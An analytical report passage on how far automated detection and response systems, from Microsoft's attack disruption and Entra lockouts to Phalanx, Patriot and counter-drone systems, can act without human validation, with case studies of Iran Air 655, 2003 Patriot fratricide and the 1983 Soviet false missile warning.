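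Precision was 81.0% for alerts about what intruders do after a successful break-in, but 72.9% for alerts about the break-in itself. Some of the gap could be chance, because customers graded only 118 break-in alerts. Freitas and Gharib also suggest, plausibly, that there is less evidence at the start of an attack. If so, the system would have to act on the weakest evidence when containment would do the most good.

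### How automatic containment works

The Microsoft agent described above only raises alerts. Microsoft uses a separate feature of its Defender security products, called attack disruption, for automatic containment.

Microsoft describes three steps. The system first combines signals from computers, user accounts, email and online applications into a single incident. It then identifies the accounts and machines the attacker controls, and finally contains them without waiting for approval. It can take several kinds of action:

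| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Contain a device | Blocks traffic between the suspected device and the organisation's protected machines |
| Isolate a device | Cuts off most of the device's own network traffic for a limited time |
| Disable a user | Suspends the account |
| Contain a user | Restricts what the account can do on protected machines without suspending it |

Suppose the accountant in the earlier example had typed her password into a fake sign-in page. The page could pass the password to the real service and steal the session cookie, the small file that keeps her signed in. One odd login would be weak evidence of an attack, but a known phishing email followed by that login and a new rule forwarding her mail would be much stronger. According to Microsoft's description of this type of attack, once the system is confident enough, it automatically disables her account and deals with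 the stolen cookie.

Microsoft says the system acts with "99% or higher" confidence, by which it means the precision of its detectors. It tests new detectors in an audit mode, then releases them gradually.

The 99% threshold is very strict for a reversible action. In the earlier model, a chance of about 9% was enough to justify a brief account lock, and only firing on an aircraft required 99%. Microsoft has good reason to be cautious, because disabling a server can do far more harm than a brief account lock, and angry customers may turn the feature off. But a stricter threshold leaves more real attacks for people to handle, and the number can't be worked out from the published precision.

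The figure also comes from the vendor, Microsoft, which decides which detections were correct by combining machine-learning results, signals from its other products and expert judgement. If the detector and the other software share a blind spot, Microsoft may count a mistake as a success. One detection can also lead to several actions, so a single error may lock several users out.

Security staff can reverse every action. The incident page shows a banner and lists the affected accounts and machines. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, staff can release a device or re-enable a user from the same page. They can also exclude accounts, devices and network addresses in advance, although Microsoft advises against this because an attacker could use an excluded account.

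Microsoft says this leaves the security team in full control, but the team can undo an action only after it has taken effect. If nobody is watching at 3 a.m., the system is fully autonomous in practice, and an employee it locks out by mistake stays locked out until someone reads the alert.

### A weekend of false lockouts

In April 2025, Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra, locked legitimate users out of their accounts at many organisations at once. The 99% figure is for attack disruption, a separate Microsoft system, so this failure is not evidence against it.

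The trouble began when Microsoft mistakenly recorded some users' refresh tokens, the digital keys that keep people signed in, instead of only information about them. According to SOCRadar, the company noticed this on Friday 18 April. It cancelled the affected tokens as a precaution, which Cyber Security News reports accidentally triggered alerts that users' passwords had leaked. Entra then treated the accounts as compromised and blocked them.

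Microsoft said the false alerts affected a small percentage of users and occurred between 4:00 and 9:00 UTC on 20 April, but users reported earlier lockouts. Field Effect's *Issue in Microsoft's "leaked credentials" feature triggers widespread lockouts* (2025) says administrators noticed them on the evening of 18 April. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) is a first-hand account of a lockout on the morning of Saturday 19 April. Many administrators blamed MACE, a feature for detecting leaked passwords that Microsoft introduced the same weekend, so there may have been more than one cause.

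The scale of the lockouts is hard to establish. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* describes many reports, including one from an administrator with about half a dozen blocked accounts. Microsoft's "small percentage" could still be a large number of people because so many use its service. There is also no reliable figure for overall recovery time. The Office 365 writer regained access by changing the password, which is quick for an administrator but may take much longer for an employee who has to reach a help desk at the weekend.

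Human validation might have prevented some of the lockouts. Several of the flagged accounts had passwords that their owners used nowhere else, and a reviewer who saw many such accounts flagged together could have become suspicious. The reviewer would also have had time to check, at least for accounts with strong multi-factor authentication, because a leaked password alone is not enough to sign in to them. But a reviewer who saw just one account would have had little reason to doubt Microsoft's warning. The Office 365 writer suspected a false positive but changed the password anyway, because that was easier than taking the risk.

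Limiting how many accounts the system could block in an hour without approval would have addressed the main danger more directly. The fault affected many organisations in the same weekend, whereas one analyst's mistake usually affects only one.

Mistaken containment can do more damage than a blocked account. *SecODD* (2026), a proposal for setting limits on autonomous cyber defence, describes a hypothetical case in which an agent sees a server renaming files in bulk, a common sign of ransomware. The agent disconnects the server from the network and ends users' sessions, which takes down a service that customers rely on, but the renaming was part of an approved data migration. *SecODD* proposes requiring two independent signs of ransomware, returning control to people when information about planned changes is missing, and suspending the agent's authority after repeated mistakes on the same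 kind of system.

The global CrowdStrike outage of 2024 shows that security software can disrupt the systems it protects, but *SecODD* does not count it as a false positive in automatic containment.

### What an independent audit would need

The number of automatic containment actions that staff reverse does not give an error rate. Staff also release accounts and machines after dealing with a real attack, so many reversals follow correct decisions. Some mistakes never appear as reversals because the user changes a password and carries on.

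An auditor would instead need the full record of each action, including the evidence available at the time, the accounts and machines affected, and when normal service returned. The record should also include planned maintenance, or the auditor cannot recognise the file migration in the *SecODD* example. Independent analysts should then judge a random sample of cases without seeing the system's verdict. They would need to examine about 300 actions and find no mistakes to be 95% confident that precision was at least 99%. Few customers would have that many actions, so the vendor would have to share records from across its customers.

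The auditor would also have to look at attacks the system did not act on, or a system could score well by containing only the most obvious ones. Planted attacks could help, as they do in controlled tests.

Measuring the benefit of automation requires comparing it with people handling similar cases. Microsoft's audit mode could allow this, because it records what a detector would have done while leaving the response to staff. A vendor could randomly assign lower-risk cases to audit mode or automatic action, then compare how far attacks spread, how many actions were wrongful and how long recovery took. Withholding containment during an active ransomware attack would be hard to justify, so auditors would probably have to rely on simulated attacks on real networks for the most urgent cases.

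## Field records from air and drone defence

Armed forces automated some decisions to fire decades before security companies automated account locks, even though staff can reverse a mistaken lock but not a burst of gunfire. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, found that at least 89 countries had automatic air defence systems.

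### Weapons that already fire by themselves

Air defence systems typically have both a human-in-the-loop and a human-on-the-loop mode. Which one a crew uses depends largely on the target and the time available.

| System | Target | Usual arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Active protection on armoured vehicles | Anti-tank missiles and rockets | Fully autonomous once switched on |
| Phalanx and similar ship guns | Missiles close to impact | Human on the loop |
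| Aegis warship combat system | Aircraft and missiles | Full automatic mode only for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles |
| Patriot and Iron Dome | Missiles and rockets | In or on the loop, depending on the threat |
| Super aEgis II sentry gun | People | Human in the loop |

Armed forces publish little about their rules for opening fire, so SIPRI's entry for ship guns is an assumption based on their role as a last line of defence.

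Active protection systems, which fire at a missile or rocket just before it hits a vehicle, have the least time to react. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it is fired from at least 400 metres away. No person could approve or interrupt the system's shot in that time, although the crew can switch the system off beforehand.

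The sentry gun, by contrast, has moved towards human control. The South Korean company DODAAM originally built it to detect, warn and shoot intruders without approval. Prospective customers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and give the order to fire. The company told reporters that all its customers used this mode. The gun recognises people mainly by heat and movement, so it cannot distinguish a soldier from a civilian. An operator also has far more time to respond to an intruder on foot than to a missile.

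### How the Phalanx ship gun selects a target

Phalanx is a radar-guided, six-barrelled gun that has been in service since 1980. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) describes it as the only deployed weapon of its type that can search, evaluate, track, fire and check for a kill by itself. Its purpose is to respond faster than people can when a threat is seconds from impact, writes Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*. The naval reference site NavWeaps sets out the sequence:

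1. The crew loads the gun, switches it on and selects automatic mode.
2. The search radar picks up an approaching object about 10 nautical miles (18.5 kilometres) away. Software tracks the object and gives it a priority.
3. At about 5 miles, a second radar locks on.
4. At about 2 miles, the gun opens fire. The radar follows both the bullets and the target, and the software corrects the aim.
5. The gun stops when the target vanishes from the radar, or when it abruptly changes speed and direction as it breaks up. The gun then turns to the next target.

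Before firing, the software checks that the object is getting closer, that it can hit the ship, and that its speed is between a minimum and a maximum that the operator can adjust. Software and mechanical stops also prevent the gun from firing into the ship's structure.

None of Phalanx's three tests establishes what the object is. The system does not read the transponder signals that identify friendly aircraft, so an allied jet flying towards the ship at the right speed could pass all three. The crew has to judge the context in advance by deciding when to switch the gun on, setting the speed limits and keeping friendly aircraft out of the way. SIPRI notes that many air defence crews also load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into their systems to mark zones where firing is safe.

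A person can still stop the gun but may have little time to do so. A missile flying at 300 metres a second would reach the point where the gun opens fire about 50 seconds after first detection and less than 20 seconds after lock-on. That may be enough time to veto one engagement, but the software can process six threats at a time, and a person is unlikely to have enough time when several missiles arrive together.

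This arrangement is much safer on the open sea. Few harmless objects fly fast and straight at a warship, so most objects that pass the tests are likely to be real threats, and stray bullets usually fall into the water. A mistake there is unlikely to be catastrophic for bystanders, though Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* points out that it could be.

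The US Army uses Centurion, a land version of Phalanx, to protect bases from rockets and mortar shells. It engages only incoming projectiles, whereas the ship version can also fire at fast boats. SIPRI attributes this difference mainly to the higher risk on land of hitting the wrong target or bystanders. Centurion also uses ammunition that self-destructs in the air, so that live rounds do not land on friendly troops.

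A city would be harder still, especially if the threat were a drone. Speed separates missiles from most harmless traffic, but a propeller-driven attack drone flies about as fast as a light aircraft. Lowering the minimum speed enough to include the drone would also make light aircraft and some helicopters eligible targets.

In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile of the ship. Phalanx failures have involved both people and software. In 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit USS Stark and killed 37 sailors while the ship's Phalanx was on standby. In 1991, a Phalanx in automatic mode fired at a cloud of radar decoys and hit an American battleship. In 1996, a Japanese officer using manual control gave the order that brought down an American aircraft. Judging from these cases which mode is safer would require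 a count of how often crews used each one.

### From detecting a drone to stopping it

Speed and course are not enough to identify a drone, so defenders combine several sensors. Radar measures an object's position and speed from its echo, and some radars can also detect the pattern that spinning propellers add to that echo. Radio receivers can detect signals between a drone and its controller. Microphones pick up the sound of the propellers, and ordinary and thermal cameras let an operator see the object.

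Each sensor has blind spots. Small drones can look like birds on radar, and fog or glare can obscure them on camera. A radio receiver may miss a drone that flies a programmed route without a radio link. Software therefore combines the sensors' readings into a single track, a step called fusion.

Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026), in *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems*, describe the operator's tasks at a fixed site or with a mobile unit. Combined with SIPRI's account of weapons, they give a typical chain:

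| Stage | Software's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Picks out possible objects from sensor signals | Watch for alerts and odd tracks |
| Fusion | Combines signals into one track | Resolve contradictions and recover lost tracks |
| Classification | Labels the object as a drone, bird or aircraft | Check the label, often with a camera |
| Identification | Searches databases and reads identification signals | Decide whether the drone is authorised and judge its pilot's intent |
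| Assignment | Ranks threats and may propose a weapon | Choose a response or alert whoever has authority |
| Jamming or firing | Aims and, in some modes, fires | Approve each action or supervise |

At civilian sites, the person who validates an alert often has no authority to act on it. According to Doroftei and colleagues, most European Union countries allow authorised organisations to detect drones but reserve jamming them or shooting them down for the military or specialised police. An airport operator who validates an alert within seconds may therefore still have to wait for one of these forces to respond.

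### Independent trials of drone detectors

INTERPOL ran one of the more realistic public trials at Oslo's Gardermoen airport in September 2021. It documented 61 tests of 17 counter-drone systems over three days, while more than 2,025 aircraft took off or landed. The organisers recorded what each operator saw on screen and compared it with the drone's flight log. They scored measures such as time of first detection, position accuracy and the number of false positives.

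The systems were better at detecting popular brands of drone, because radio detectors compare signals with a library of known models. INTERPOL used unmodified drones from shops and warned that custom-built ones might have produced different results. The suppliers' trained staff operated the equipment, whereas an airport would rely on its own employees or the police. Both choices probably made the systems look better than they would in daily use. But suppliers had only nine hours to set up and test their equipment, and many wanted longer.

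A detection range measured at one site may not apply at another. Buildings, radio interference and materials that absorb signals can severely reduce it. INTERPOL found that suppliers did most of their testing in open places, unlike those where customers would use the systems. It recommends testing a detector at the site it will protect and testing again when nearby infrastructure changes.

American airports have had similar difficulties with drone detection. In a 2018 letter reported by Insurance Journal (2018), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote that crowded radio frequencies made drones hard to detect and that some systems lost a drone when it stopped moving. The systems also produced so many false alarms that airports needed large numbers of people to monitor them.

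The FAA has since tested newer systems at five airports. In Defense Daily's *FAA Drone Detection And Mitigation Testing Shows Mixed Results*, an official reported that 62% of the detection technologies and 33% of those for stopping drones completed the programme. These figures do not show how well the systems worked, which the FAA was still analysing. In another Defense Daily report, an official said that drones not made by DJI, the leading manufacturer, are especially difficult to detect because they are small and fast, their signals are less predictable, and they can "mimic birds".

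Research tests give more detailed error rates. *Detection of sUAS in Urban Environments using Multi-Antenna Micro-Doppler Radar* (2026) reports tests of five drone models using a radar that detects propeller movement. With a clear line of sight, detection rates ranged from 60% for the smallest model to 97% for the easiest to detect. Overall, the software caught 87% of drones, and 81% of the objects it labelled as drones were drones.

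That precision would be much lower at most real sites. If the software classified objects only as "drone" or "not a drone", its 86% overall accuracy implies that about four in ten test samples were drones and that it wrongly flagged about 15% of the others. With the same error rates at a site where one object in 100 was a drone, only about 6% of its alerts would be real.

Birds also make camera-based drone detection less reliable. *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of anti-drone research, lists an image-recognition method with an average precision of 0.97 on one collection of drone videos but only 0.50 on a collection chosen to test whether software can tell drones from birds. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed drones and false detections. The first result alone would give a buyer a very misleading idea of how the method might perform near a coast or landfill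 site. The survey also describes a system that reduced false alarms by combining cameras with sound.

Radio detectors can report a drone when only a controller is switched on. *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection* (2026) describes a detector that distinguished active drone links from background signals with 99.2% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes. But when researchers switched on a controller with no aircraft connected, the detector reported a linked drone in 30 of 60 scans. The usual test had missed this fault because it included no scans of a controller alone.

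The researchers then trained the detector on controller-only scans and set a limit on false confirmations. Across three drone models, the false confirmation rate fell from 35% to 5%, but the share of real links that the detector confirmed also fell, from 90% to 40%. The detector left 42% of scans undecided. A person with a camera could resolve some of these, but only if the drone were visible and there were time to look. The researchers worked indoors at distances of about two metres, so the percentages may be quite different outdoors.

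### How much work falls to the operator

Doroftei and colleagues write that in many dangerous situations, operators may have only "a few tens of seconds" to detect a drone, classify it, alert others and respond. The automated steps can be quick. SIPRI reports that Rapier, then Britain's main air defence missile, took six seconds from detection to launch. In a slower civilian response, checking the alert and finding someone with authority to act may take much of the time.

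Doroftei and colleagues drew on trials in COURAGEOUS, a European project to standardise tests of counter-drone systems. They found that operators often have to watch a map, a radar display and camera footage while also talking to other agencies. False alarms tire them and make them worse at telling real drones from harmless objects. When several drones appear together, operators can end up reacting to each new alert instead of anticipating where the drones are going.

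More automation does not always speed up validation. An operator who cannot see why software changed a label from "bird" to "drone" may spend longer checking the label, or may trust it too readily. Doroftei and colleagues recommend showing operators how certain the classification is and how old the latest sensor reading is. They also found that operators worked faster when a camera automatically turned to the track they selected, and when the latest picture, radio signal and flight path appeared together.

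These recommendations are plausible, but the paper gives no decision times or error rates to show how much each change helps. It proposes useful measures, including the time from an alert to the operator's acknowledgement, from selecting a track to pointing a camera at the target, and from the alert to a verified decision. Testers could record these while gradually increasing the number of objects on the screen to several dozen. Comparing experienced operators with an automatic classifier on the same tracks would show whether validation removed enough false positives to justify the delay.

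### Crewed and automatic interception in Ukraine

Crewed aircraft still intercept many drones in Ukraine. Justin Bronk writes in RUSI's *Options for a NATO Multinational Drone-Interception Squadron* (September 2026) that Ukraine's F-16s have shot down well over 1,000 one-way attack drones since 2024. The total shows that pilots can do this repeatedly in combat, but it is not a success rate because it excludes the drones they chased and failed to stop.

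The work is difficult to automate or even simplify. Ground controllers can direct a crew to roughly the right place, but the crew must then find a small, matt-black drone, often at night and while Russian jamming disrupts satellite navigation. Some drones turn or dive when their sensors detect a spotlight or laser. Bronk recommends that aircraft without a suitable radar carry a second crew member to search with a thermal camera while the pilot flies. In this arrangement, people do much of the detection and tracking as well as the target validation.

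Ukraine also uses small interceptor drones. In the simplest version, a pilot watches video from the interceptor's camera and steers it into the target. Other versions add automatic terminal guidance for the last part of the flight. The pilot selects the target on the screen, and software tracks it and steers the interceptor until impact. This can help if jamming cuts the video link or if the target turns faster than the pilot can react.

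With terminal guidance, the human decision comes earlier. A person remains in the loop if the pilot chooses the target, but once the software takes over, the pilot can cancel the attack only while the radio link works. If the software locks on to the wrong aircraft after the link is lost, nobody can intervene. Tests should therefore record how often the interceptor hits the pilot's chosen target, as well as how often it hits anything.

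Some attack drones may already need no pilot. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports that soldiers from Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 that their Bumblebee drones could recognise, lock on to and strike a target with or without a pilot. According to the same outlet, an analysis of wreckage found that a Russian Molniya drone had used AI to choose its own target when it hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, killing three people. Investigators can identify a drone's software from its wreckage, but it is harder for them to establish that no person selected the target.

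Both examples are attacks on ground targets, so they do not show how well this kind of guidance works against flying drones. The sky usually contains fewer objects to confuse the software, but the target moves quickly and may be visible only briefly. Automatic interception would also need to avoid Ukrainian drones and aircraft in the same airspace.

### Drones over NATO countries

Russian drones, and occasionally stray Ukrainian ones, entered NATO airspace more often in 2025 and 2026. In September 2025, Dutch F-35 fighters shot down several Russian drones over Poland. Romanian F-16s shot down at least three during incursions in July 2026, and a Spanish fighter shot down another the following month. In September, Italian fighters destroyed an unidentified drone over Lithuania.

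The Lithuanian case suggests that a defender does not always need to know who launched a drone before firing. Shooting down a friendly drone could be embarrassing and expensive, but it would not kill a crew. It is much more important to check that nobody is aboard and that the missile or debris will not hit people below. Software could help with both checks if it had reliable flight plans and population maps, although a pilot might notice an aircraft missing from the records.

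A pilot fired the weapon in these interceptions, so a person was in the loop at least at that point. The dates and aircraft types do not show who had to authorise the shot or how long permission took. Governments could show the effect of authorisation by releasing the times of first detection, the request to fire, the permission and the shot.

Even short delays matter against the newest Russian drones. The jet-powered Geran-4 cruises at 350 to 500 kilometres an hour, so it would travel about 29 to 42 kilometres during a five-minute wait for permission. In that time it might reach a town or leave the country, but a crew might also recognise a civilian aircraft or wait until the drone was over open countryside.

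A fair assessment would also need to include incursions in which nobody fired, which a list of successful shootdowns leaves out. In those cases, slow authorisation may have let a drone escape, or caution may have prevented a dangerous shot.

Crewed interception is also hard to scale up. Bronk reports that Ukraine's heavy use of F-16s has worn out aircraft and contributed to a serious shortage of missiles. Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia produces around 3,000 jet-powered attack drones a month. Bronk proposes a NATO squadron of two-seat training jets with cheaper weapons, which would keep people in charge of each interception while reducing its cost. The squadron would still need enough trained crews, and commanders who regularly practise directing them.

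### What the published record leaves out

Published results often mix tests, exercises and combat, although each supports a different conclusion:

| System | Published result | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Early Phalanx | Shot down every missile fired at a retired destroyer | Test |
| US Marine Corps MADIS | Fired at a drone in the Philippines in April 2025 | Exercise |
| Centurion | Defeated 105 attacks by 2008, according to its manufacturer | Combat |
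| Ukrainian F-16s | Shot down well over 1,000 attack drones | Combat |

The test and the exercise show what the equipment can do when operators know that a target is coming. They provide little evidence about false positives during months of routine watch. The combat totals are more relevant to wartime performance, but neither includes the number of attempts. Centurion's 105 successes, for example, would be a success rate of about 95% if it faced 110 attacks, but only 35% if it faced 300.

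Secrecy makes these gaps hard to fill. INTERPOL presented its Oslo findings in a closed conference session and was careful not to reveal too many details, according to Unmanned Airspace. GAO, the US congressional watchdog, published a version of its report on drones near airports without some of the sensitive information behind its conclusions. Announcements may also describe tests without giving results. *TSA cUAS Testing Support* (Chen, 2026) reports that FAA staff observed counter-drone trials at a Florida air base in July 2026, but gives no detection rates.

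*Belgium hosts trial to standardise C-UAS evaluation* (Savage, 2023) describes a COURAGEOUS trial that was part of an effort to let buyers compare counter-drone systems reliably. *Courageous test methods for counter UAS systems* explains that the organisers of one trial compared each system's data with the drone's true flight path but did not rank the systems, because they were evaluating the test method. Doroftei and colleagues kept the systems they discuss anonymous to protect confidential data.

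Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a list of the drones that an airport's radar misses would help an attacker choose one. But commercial and political interests also favour publishing successes, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether an organisation has withheld a result for security reasons or to avoid embarrassment.

Test organisers could release more data without exposing a particular site by combining results from many systems. They could publish the number of false tracks per hour, the share of drones missed and the time operators took to verify an alert. Separate figures for birds, ordinary aircraft and authorised drones would show where human validation helps. Armed forces could publish delayed annual totals of attempted interceptions, cancelled engagements and mistaken shots.

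## Investigations of mistaken shootdowns and false warnings

Armed forces rarely publish totals of mistaken shots, but they often investigate the worst ones. Their inquiries can show, sometimes second by second, what a machine displayed and how people interpreted it. Of the five incidents below, three have reasonably well-established causes, and the other two, both from 2026, remain partly unexplained.

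| Incident | Machine's output | Who decided | Time to decide | Main explanation so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | A climbing aircraft of unknown type | Captain of a US warship | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Crew misidentified it and misreported its altitude |
| Patriot losses, 2003 | Friendly jets classified as missiles | Crews trained to trust the software | Not published | Poor identification equipment, isolated batteries, too little operator control |
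| Soviet missile warning, 1983 | Five launches from the United States | Duty officer | A few minutes | Sunlight reflected from clouds |
| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Not published | Reportedly a Kuwaiti pilot | Not published | Under investigation |
| El Paso laser, 2026 | Not published | Laser's operators, then the aviation authority | Not published | Disputed |

### An airliner mistaken for a fighter

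On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The airliner was on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). He had recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system of its radar data and most of its operators' actions. They show that the aircraft climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, flying at about 380 knots (700 kilometres an hour) inside its assigned air corridor. But Captain Rogers, who commanded the ship, heard that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards him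 and speeding up.

The mistake developed in stages:

1. As the aircraft left the coast, an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". Standing instructions required that label for every aircraft coming from Iran.
2. The identification supervisor queried the aircraft's transponder and saw a military code that intelligence reports linked to Iranian F-14s. However, he had left his equipment listening to the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away from it. The reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground.
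3. He announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal network, and another operator attached that label to the aircraft's symbol on a large shared screen.
4. The crew sent repeated warnings on a military and a civilian emergency frequency. Nobody answered, probably because the airliner's pilot was busy talking to air traffic controllers.
5. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, an operator reported that the aircraft was losing altitude.

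Rogers had permission to fire once the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles (37 kilometres), but he waited more than a minute longer, partly because his crew had detected no radar signals from it. Before the aircraft came that close, an officer had stood up and said that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers had raised a hand to acknowledge him. Nobody used the extra time to settle that doubt. The altitude reports that reached Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, after which they were wrong.

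The large screen could not show the aircraft's altitude, but a small display on each console could, so checking it would have taken only a glance. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that Rogers's main air-defence adviser could have seen on his own console that the aircraft was climbing. The adviser relied on his colleagues instead, later explaining that he "had no reason to doubt them".

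Contextual judgement, the usual argument for putting a person in the loop, made the crew more likely to mistake the airliner for a fighter. They had a timetable of commercial flights, but this one had left 27 minutes late. They knew that F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas and that intelligence staff expected an attack around the 4 July holiday. They also remembered the missile attack on USS Stark the year before. Navy medical specialists suggested that crew members who were already convinced they faced a fighter unconsciously distorted new information to fit, which the specialists called "scenario fulfillment".

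Fogarty found no negligence and wrote that Iran shared the responsibility because it had let an airliner fly towards a gun battle. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, held Iran principally responsible. A memorandum to Crist, reproduced in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), said that an administrative censure he had reported should be withdrawn. American officers were judging an American crew without the airliner's flight recorder, so their conclusions about blame deserve less confidence than the recorded data.

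### What the ship's displays showed

Several accounts of the shootdown misstate the ship's data, or at least go beyond it. In the earliest, Crowe told the public that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor. Fogarty's findings later contradicted all of these claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

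The inquiry accepted that the identification supervisor's separate indicator showed the military transponder code once, contrary to Snopes's claim that none of the ship's consoles did. The claim is true of the main Aegis record, which contains only the airliner's own code, of a type that both civil and military aircraft use. The supervisor therefore attached a real signal to the wrong aircraft, and the equipment made this easy because he had to move its listening area by hand. Fogarty recommended finding a way to make the listening area follow the selected aircraft automatically.

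The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a reused track number as the cause of the false report that the airliner was descending. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474, but its computers soon replaced this with 4131, the number another ship had assigned. According to this account, Rogers asked about 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots. By then, 4474 had been reassigned to a different aircraft, which was descending at that speed.

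The 1988 inquiry contains some support for this. A British warship reused 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 nautical miles away, and someone on the Vincennes called up that aircraft's data for five seconds. The aircraft's speed was 448 knots. Fogarty concluded that no two aircraft had shared the airliner's new number on the data link, but someone could still have asked about the old one. The recordings cannot settle the matter because they did not capture what Rogers and his closest advisers selected on their own consoles.

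The reused number cannot be the whole explanation, though, because one operator reported the descent several times. If stress caused the error, the remedy is training and choosing the right people, but if the cause was an outdated number, the software should have made the change obvious to every user.

Witnesses' memories of these events were unreliable. The aircraft passed through 7,800 feet as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, but an air controller remembered it being at that height when it was 6 nautical miles away.

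The crew of USS Sides, a smaller American warship about 18 nautical miles away, understood the situation better. Its captain saw the aircraft at 11,000 feet, judged it no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. Two of his crew took it for a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca. The Naval History and Heritage Command says the captain had correctly concluded that it was an airliner but did not tell the Vincennes, because he assumed that its Aegis radar gave a better picture than his own.

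### Friendly aircraft labelled as missiles

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. Hawley (2007) writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the Patriot system misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

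The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence department, notes that the Patriots had no assigned role against aircraft in that war. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The physicist Theodore Postol says in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that the Patriots had no reason to fire at any aeroplane because Iraq's air force was grounded. His reasoning is sound, but a rule against shooting at aircraft could not protect a jet that the crew believed was a missile unless they first doubted the classification.

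The control station gave them limited means to do so. It showed the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery, said in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) that operators saw incoming missiles that did not exist and that friendly aircraft sometimes appeared as missiles. Riggs counts three attacks on friendly targets in 12 uses of the system, whereas Hawley counts two in 11. The Defense Science Board describes a third friendly-fire incident, but in that one an American aircraft fired at a Patriot battery.

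The identification equipment should have provided an independent check, since friendly aircraft answer a coded radio query. The Defense Science Board said it performed "very poorly" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed a weakness already seen in many exercises. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports that the Tornado's transponder failed to identify it as friendly, and that the Patriot crew lacked equipment that might have prevented the shot. Batteries, ships and radar aircraft also shared much less information than commanders assumed, and some batteries had only a poor link to their own battalion headquarters.

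It is less clear how much control the crews had. The Defense Science Board describes the operating procedure as "largely automatic", with operators trained to trust the software. Its public summary does not give the mode each battery was in when it fired, so a person may have approved one or both shots. But Hawley does not count uncritical agreement with the machine as effective human control.

Hawley, who worked for the US Army Research Laboratory, traces the losses to decisions made years earlier. Designers automated more and more functions and left operators to handle whatever remained, without finding out whether people could do so reliably. Operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but operators did not learn this in training. Crews practised fixed drills, and the Patriot force encouraged them to react quickly and trust the system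 without question. An Army board of inquiry concluded that the weapon was "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

The system did well at its main task. Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Defense Science Board judged that eight of the interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did. Friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, and the batteries shot down two, or one for every 20,500 sorties. That is a very low error rate, but friendly aircraft still made up two of the 11 targets, or 18%. Intrusion detectors have the same base-rate problem. The board estimated that, with some 60 batteries monitoring the sky, there could have been millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft.

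### A missile warning the duty officer rejected

Early on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm within minutes. Soviet investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

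Petrov gave his reasons in interviews years later. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles rather than five. He also distrusted the satellite system, which he thought the military had rushed into service, and ground radars had not detected anything. The lack of radar detection was weak evidence at first, because missiles launched from America would have taken several more minutes to come within range. Petrov described the decision as close to a guess.

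The odds formula used earlier for intrusion alerts shows why the number of missiles mattered. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of an American attack on any night were 1 to 10,000. Suppose also that a real attack had a 1% chance of appearing as five missiles, while the system falsely reported a handful of missiles on one night in 1,000. The alert would then be ten times as likely during an attack as on a peaceful night, which would raise the odds of an attack only to 1 to 1,000.

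If the screen had shown hundreds of missiles, the odds of a real attack would have been close to even, assuming that a real attack had a 90% chance of looking like that and that a false alarm on that scale occurred on one night in 10,000. Petrov therefore had good reason to doubt a mass attack, but the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a small surprise strike aimed at Soviet leaders.

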